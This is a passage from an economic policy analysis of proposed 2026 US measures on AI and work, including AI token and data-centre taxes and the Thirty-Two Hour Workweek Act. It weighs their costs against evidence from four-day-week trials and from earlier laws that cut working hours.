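Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. A company would calculate one tax on its taxable revenue and another on the value of its tokens, the small units of text or data that AI models process, and pay the larger. At the starting rates, the token tax would be larger only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue, which could happen if it gave away much of its service or used it internally. The rates would rise once unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, passed 5%, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

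Rep. Greg Casar's office argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would save jobs by offsetting existing tax breaks for automation. But a 3% tax would save few jobs. If a $1,000 AI subscription could do the work of a $50,000 employee, an extra $30 would not change the employer's decision. The jobs program would do more, but its funding would be limited at first. Every $100 billion in taxable revenue would raise $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. That would offset less than five months of job losses at Goldman's estimate of 11,000 a month.

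Casar argues in The American Prospect that a token tax is workable because AI companies already track usage to bill their customers. Basing the tax on the tokens' value also avoids the risk that a flat fee would exceed their price. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would come to $100 per million tokens, more than developers charge for most models.

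Senator Ron Wyden's plan would tax data centers, which are easier to find than robots. The plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would also end immediate write-offs for new centers. Where a large company uses its own data center and there is no sale to tax, the government would estimate receipts as the center's costs plus a profit margin. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) proposes taxing data centers' energy use, with larger centers paying more. Both taxes would raise money from the AI boom, but neither would distinguish a data center used to help nurses from one used to replace clerks.

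### Practical and legal objections

Rinehart argues that legislators cannot easily define a robot. His example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. Many factories use these controllers on lines where people still operate the machines and check the products, so a tax on the controllers could hurt the workers it was meant to help. S. 4825 defines advanced robotics as machines that use AI to work with some independence. This definition would exclude many older factory robots, which follow fixed instructions but still replace workers. A charge per lost job would not require a definition of robots, but officials would have to decide why each job disappeared, and a new company that never hired anyone would pay nothing.

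Rinehart also calls a robot tax redundant because companies already pay taxes on profits and often on equipment. But wages are also subject to several taxes, so what matters is the total rate on each, and Acemoglu and his coauthors found that labor was taxed at a much higher total rate than capital. That answers Rinehart's objection, but it is a better reason to correct existing taxes than to add a new one.

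The risk that investment will leave the country depends on what Congress taxes. Leddy reports warnings from the Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome that restrictions or higher taxes on American data centers could push construction overseas. A company can serve American customers from a data center abroad, and Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat that case. A tax on the use of robots would be harder to escape, because a restaurant in Ohio needs its kitchen robot on site. S. 4825 would still treat many companies as American if they moved their headquarters abroad on paper, but it could not stop investors from funding foreign rivals.

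Taking half of a company's stock also invites a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population. Ordinary excise taxes avoid both problems. S. 4825 calls its levy an excise on AI activity, but the amount owed depends on how much stock a company has, and the government would get voting rights as well as money. Courts could reasonably see that as a seizure of property, as Reason describes it.

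Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that a government with such a large stake would not let AI companies fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could use other money, and would face pressure to do so if millions of people depended on the payments.

### Political and industry support

Senators disagreed about the robot tax before there was a bill. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the Washington Examiner that he was open to discussing it, and Elizabeth Warren wanted to see the details. Rick Scott of Florida opposed any new tax, and the late Lindsey Graham predicted that the bill would be "dead on arrival." S. 4825 had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Wyden's plan may have better prospects in 2027, because he is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee and in line to become its chair.

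President Trump has also discussed a public stake in AI companies, without saying how large it should be. Gates now supports taxing robots and tokens, and argues that the current tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," as Osmonbekov reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and acknowledges that it would cost his own company money.

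Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders in June 2026 and told him that the public should have a stake in AI companies, but that he could not support one of 50%. An AI company with $50 billion in revenue and a value of $1 trillion would pay $1.5 billion a year under a 3% levy, while S. 4825 would take stock worth about $500 billion. This difference helps explain why executives prefer the milder proposals. Sanders also wants the public to be able to block the companies' plans, which a tax on revenue would not allow.

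## Would a 32-hour week with no loss in pay work?

A company can cut the week from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay, without raising its labor cost per unit, if each hour of work produces 25% more. Most firms in trials have kept the shorter week, but they were mainly small, white-collar employers that had volunteered. The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act would extend the change to most hourly workers in about four years. Neither the past rate of productivity growth nor the measured effect of AI so far would raise hourly output by 25% in that time.

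### What the bill would do

Representative Mark Takano of California first introduced the bill in 2021, and Sanders followed with a Senate version in March 2024. They reintroduced it on September 8, 2026, with support from the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers (UAW), National Nurses United and other unions. The 2026 terms Sataua reported in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (2026) match the main provisions of the 2024 text.

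The bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32, so employers would owe time and a half for hours beyond 32. Longer weeks would still be legal. The change would apply to nonexempt employees, meaning most hourly workers and some salaried ones. Most salaried managers and professionals have no right to overtime pay, so they would not benefit directly.

Employers would also owe time and a half after 8 hours in a day and double pay after 12. A four-day week of ten-hour days would include eight hours of overtime. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts at $40 an hour earns $1,440 a week now and would earn $1,680 at the same hourly rate, because four hours of each shift would be overtime.

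U.S. Congress' *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2024), S. 3947, is supposed to lower the overtime threshold in steps, to 38, 36, 34 and finally 32 hours, and to stop employers from cutting weekly pay because of the change. But as written, both provisions apply only to a narrow group of workers. The paragraph that covers most workers sets the threshold at 32 hours with no delay. The steps and the pay guarantee are in a second paragraph, for workers whom the act itself brings under the overtime rules. In current law, that paragraph covers people who first gained overtime rights in 1966.

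Read literally, the bill would give workers who already have overtime rights the 32-hour threshold at once but would not guarantee their weekly pay. The sponsors clearly intend something else. The Congressional Research Service described the 2023 House version as a general phase-in, according to Congress Docket's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* (2023), and a court might accept that reading. A committee could also fix the wording in a few lines, and it should, because "no loss in pay" depends on it.

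### The cost of keeping weekly pay the same

A worker who earns $20 an hour for 40 hours makes $800 a week. If her employer must pay the same $800 for 32 hours, her hourly rate rises to $25 and each overtime hour costs $37.50. A 40-hour week would then cost $1,100, or 37.5% more. If the law protected only her $20 rate, those 40 hours would cost $880, or 10% more. But the employer could also cut her schedule to 32 hours and pay her $640, a fifth less than she earned before.

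With weekly pay protected, most employers would try to avoid the overtime. If the worker makes 100 parts in 40 hours, each part costs $8 in labor. At the same pace, she makes 80 parts in 32 hours, and each costs $10. The cost returns to $8 only if she makes 100 parts in the shorter week, or 25% more per hour.

| Stage | Overtime starts after | Hourly pay that keeps $800 a week | Increase from $20 |
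|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 38 hours | $21.05 | 5% |
| Second year | 36 hours | $22.22 | 11% |
| Third year | 34 hours | $23.53 | 18% |
| From the fourth year | 32 hours | $25.00 | 25% |

Each step would require hourly output to rise by 5% to 6%, while American productivity has typically grown by about 2% a year. At that rate a 25% gain takes about 11 years, and workers would have to take all of it as shorter hours, with no real increase in weekly pay. No rich country has done that in recent decades. The sociologist Juliet Schor told the Senate in 2025 that, by her calculation, the United States had used less than 8% of its productivity growth since 1973 to shorten hours, compared with 25% to 38% in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France. If Americans used a third of 2% annual growth to shorten hours, they would reach 32 hours in about 33 years.

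The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, warns that the bill would raise prices and eliminate jobs. The effect on prices would vary widely, depending on how much a business spends on hourly staff. If a restaurant spends a third of its budget on hourly staff and can't get the same work done in fewer hours, its total costs would rise by about 8%. For a chemical plant that spends 5% on hourly staff, the rise would be just over 1%.

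At Sanders's hearing in March 2024, Senator Bill Cassidy said small businesses that already struggled to find workers would have to hire more of them. Roger King of the HR Policy Association, which represents personnel chiefs at large companies, also opposed the bill there. Becker's Hospital Review's *32-hour workweek reaches Senate* lists the statistician Liberty Vittert as another critic. Schor, UAW president Shawn Fain and Jon Leland of Kickstarter, which had adopted a four-day week, spoke in favor.

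The pay guarantee would also treat similar workers differently. Someone who already works 32 hours at $20 an hour would still earn $640 a week, while a colleague whose week fell from 40 hours to 32 would earn $800 for the same job. New employees would have no earlier pay to protect, so a company could hire them at $20 an hour. In industries with high turnover, the guarantee could cover few workers within a few years.

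### What the voluntary trials found

*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) is the largest study of the four-day week. It followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The organizations first looked for ways to save time, such as holding fewer meetings, and then tried a four-day week at full pay for six months. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better physical and mental health. Staff at 12 comparison companies that kept their usual hours did not report similar gains.

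On average, people worked about five hours less a week, not eight, according to HealthDay. Those whose hours fell by eight or more reported the largest improvements, which is some evidence that the time off itself helped. But employees rated their own well-being, and they knew that good results might let them keep the extra day. The comparison companies were all American and included a high proportion of nonprofits and social services, according to New Atlas. The journal first rejected Fan's paper and reconsidered it after an appeal, according to the peer review file.

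The trials offer weaker evidence on output. Schor (2024) told the Senate that 91% of 202 companies had kept the schedule after at least a year, which suggests it did them no serious harm. The companies had no common measure of productivity, but they rated the effect on it at 7.7 out of 10. Resignations at the American and Canadian companies fell by 22.5%. Their average revenue rose by 30%, but revenue also rises when a company hires people or raises prices.

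A 2024 fact sheet from Sanders's office, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, cites a 35% average increase in revenue at companies in a British trial. That figure compares the trial with similar periods in earlier years. During the six-month trial itself, revenue rose by 1.4%, which is still a good result for companies that cut working time.

The five-hour average also matters here because cutting a 40-hour week to 35 requires 14% more output per hour to keep total output the same, while cutting it to 32 requires 25% more. A company can get some of that increase by canceling meetings, and Schor argues that office work tends to expand to fill the hours available. A nursing home cannot save much time this way, because its residents still need staff there on Fridays.

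Most of the trial companies were white-collar firms, and many white-collar employees are exempt from overtime rules, so the trials provide the least evidence about the workers whom the bill would affect most. The economist Michael Meeropol, who admires Schor's research, points out that a factory would have to hire more people to keep an assembly line running (Meeropol 2026). *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing* reported that client-facing employees at a public housing agency that offered reduced hours had trouble using all of their time off. Hospitals and factories can still benefit if shorter weeks reduce turnover. Temple University Hospital gave its inpatient nurse leaders a four-day week after losing half of them in two years, and Schor testified that voluntary turnover fell to zero.

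### What happened when governments cut hours

A company that joins a trial can prepare for it and drop out if it fails. A law also applies to companies that see no way to make the change work, and it affects their competitors at the same time. Trials can therefore show whether a shorter week can work for willing employers, but studies of past laws are better evidence of how a national rule affects jobs and wages.

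France lowered its standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for companies with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Like the Sanders bill, the law lowered the overtime threshold but did not ban longer weeks, and full-time employees in France still work more than 35 hours on average. The French government also cut payroll taxes for companies that shortened hours, which the Sanders bill would not do, and many unions accepted slower pay growth in return for the shorter week.

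French officials credited the policy with about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002. But strong economic growth and the payroll tax cuts in those years could have created many of those jobs without a shorter week. In *The 35-Hour Workweek in France* (2008), Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large companies with small ones, which had more time to adopt the shorter week. They found no significant effect on total employment, but more turnover at large companies and more people with second jobs.

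An earlier French law had worse results. In 1982 the government cut the week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their full pay. *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), by Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz, compared people who had been working 40 hours with those already working slightly less. It estimated that 2% to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the cut. Minimum-wage workers were the most likely to lose theirs, because employers could not hold down their hourly pay to offset the shorter week.

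In Germany, unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from the mid-1980s. Jennifer Hunt found in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999) that hourly pay rose enough to protect workers' incomes, but employment did not grow and may have fallen. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found a better result in Portugal, where fewer of the workers affected by the move from 44 hours to 40 in the late 1990s lost their jobs.

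Anthony Lepinteur found in 2019 that the French and Portuguese laws that shortened the workweek had made affected employees more satisfied with their jobs and their leisure. Those laws cut hours by about a tenth at most, while the Sanders bill would cut them by a fifth. Its effects could be more than twice as large, because companies would probably use the easiest ways to save time first.

### Can AI supply the extra output?

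Supporters of the bill often cite an estimate that AI could let 35 million Americans, or 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Sataua attributes it to a 2026 analysis by Schor, but Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) published the same figures for Autonomy, a British think tank that favors shorter hours. Sanders's office was already using the figures in 2024, so they are not new evidence about the AI systems of 2026.

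The estimate assumes that employers adopt language models widely and that all the gains go to workers as free time, rather than to higher pay, profits or lower prices. Autonomy itself called the result "an opportunity and not a destiny," according to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*. Some of the arithmetic is also odd. The paper equates 35 million workers with 28% of the workforce, which implies a total of 125 million, but it also equates 128 million workers with 71%, which implies 180 million. Even if the estimate is right, 72% of the workforce would not produce enough extra output to pay for the shorter week.

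Other forecasts are much lower. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from September 2025, projected a 1.5% gain by 2035. That would let a 40-hour worker work about 35 minutes less each week. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the projection may be far too low. The paper also found that AI would affect the lowest-paid occupations least, which is a problem for a bill that mainly covers hourly workers.

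In software development, the gain from AI can depend heavily on how output is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If developers worked the same hours as before, a 30% rise in releases would be enough to make up for the hours lost in a 32-hour week. But downloads did not rise in proportion, so the extra releases may have been worth less to users. Most software developers are also exempt from overtime, so the bill would not give them a shorter week.

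*AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) offers two plausible explanations for the flat national figures so far. Companies may need years to reorganize around AI before the gains show up, or the gains may be modest.

Hours could still fall in jobs that AI barely changes. Barbers got the 40-hour week too, although a haircut takes about as long as it did in 1900. Haircuts became more expensive compared with manufactured goods, but people could afford them because the economy had become more productive. Economic growth from AI could cover the cost of shorter hours in nursing and restaurants in the same way, but the growth would have to come first.

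Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase has predicted that the next generation will work three and a half days a week, and OpenAI has urged companies to try four-day weeks without cutting pay, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Urges U.S. Employers and Policymakers to Adopt Four-Day Weeks* (2026). A trial lets a company find out whether it has the extra output to support a shorter week before committing to one. The bill would require the company to maintain pay even without that extra output.

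### Would shorter weeks save jobs or speed up automation?

Fain told the 2024 hearing that his union had fought for a 30-hour week in the 1930s, according to Fortune (2024). One aim then was to divide scarce work among more people. Schor similarly argues that if AI lets each person do more and the week stays the same length, employers will need fewer people. She notes that annual hours fell by about a third between 1870 and 1970, which reduced the number of new jobs the economy had to create as machines took over old ones.

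The argument works if a company's sales stay the same. For example, a company might need 4,000 hours of work a week and pay each employee $800. If AI then raises output per hour by 25%, 3,200 hours are enough to produce the same output.

| | Without AI | With AI | Weekly savings from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week | 100 people, $80,000 | 80 people, $64,000 | $16,000 |
| 32-hour week, same weekly pay | 125 people, $100,000 | 100 people, $80,000 | $20,000 |

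With AI, the shorter week preserves 20 jobs but uses up all of the $16,000 the company would otherwise have saved. A foreign rival on a 40-hour week could use its own savings to cut prices, and if the American company lost customers, it would need fewer than 100 people.

The company could also keep 80 people on 40 hours and pay overtime, at a cost of $88,000. Employing 100 people on 32 hours would save $8,000, or $400 for each extra employee. But employers spent about $390 a week on a typical family health plan in 2025, which would use up nearly all of the savings. Meeropol suggests that a national health plan such as Medicare for All, Sanders's first priority as chair, could change this calculation. It would help most if the taxes to fund it did not rise with each new hire.

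The shorter week also makes automation more attractive, because each hour of labor it replaces is more expensive. In the example, the savings from AI rise from $16,000 to $20,000. If everyone worked 32 hours for the same annual pay, the hours that a $50,000 warehouse worker now covers would cost $62,500, so a robot that leased for $60,000 would become cheaper than the labor. A robot tax would have to be about 25% to offset this, compared with the 1% to 5% that economists' models support.
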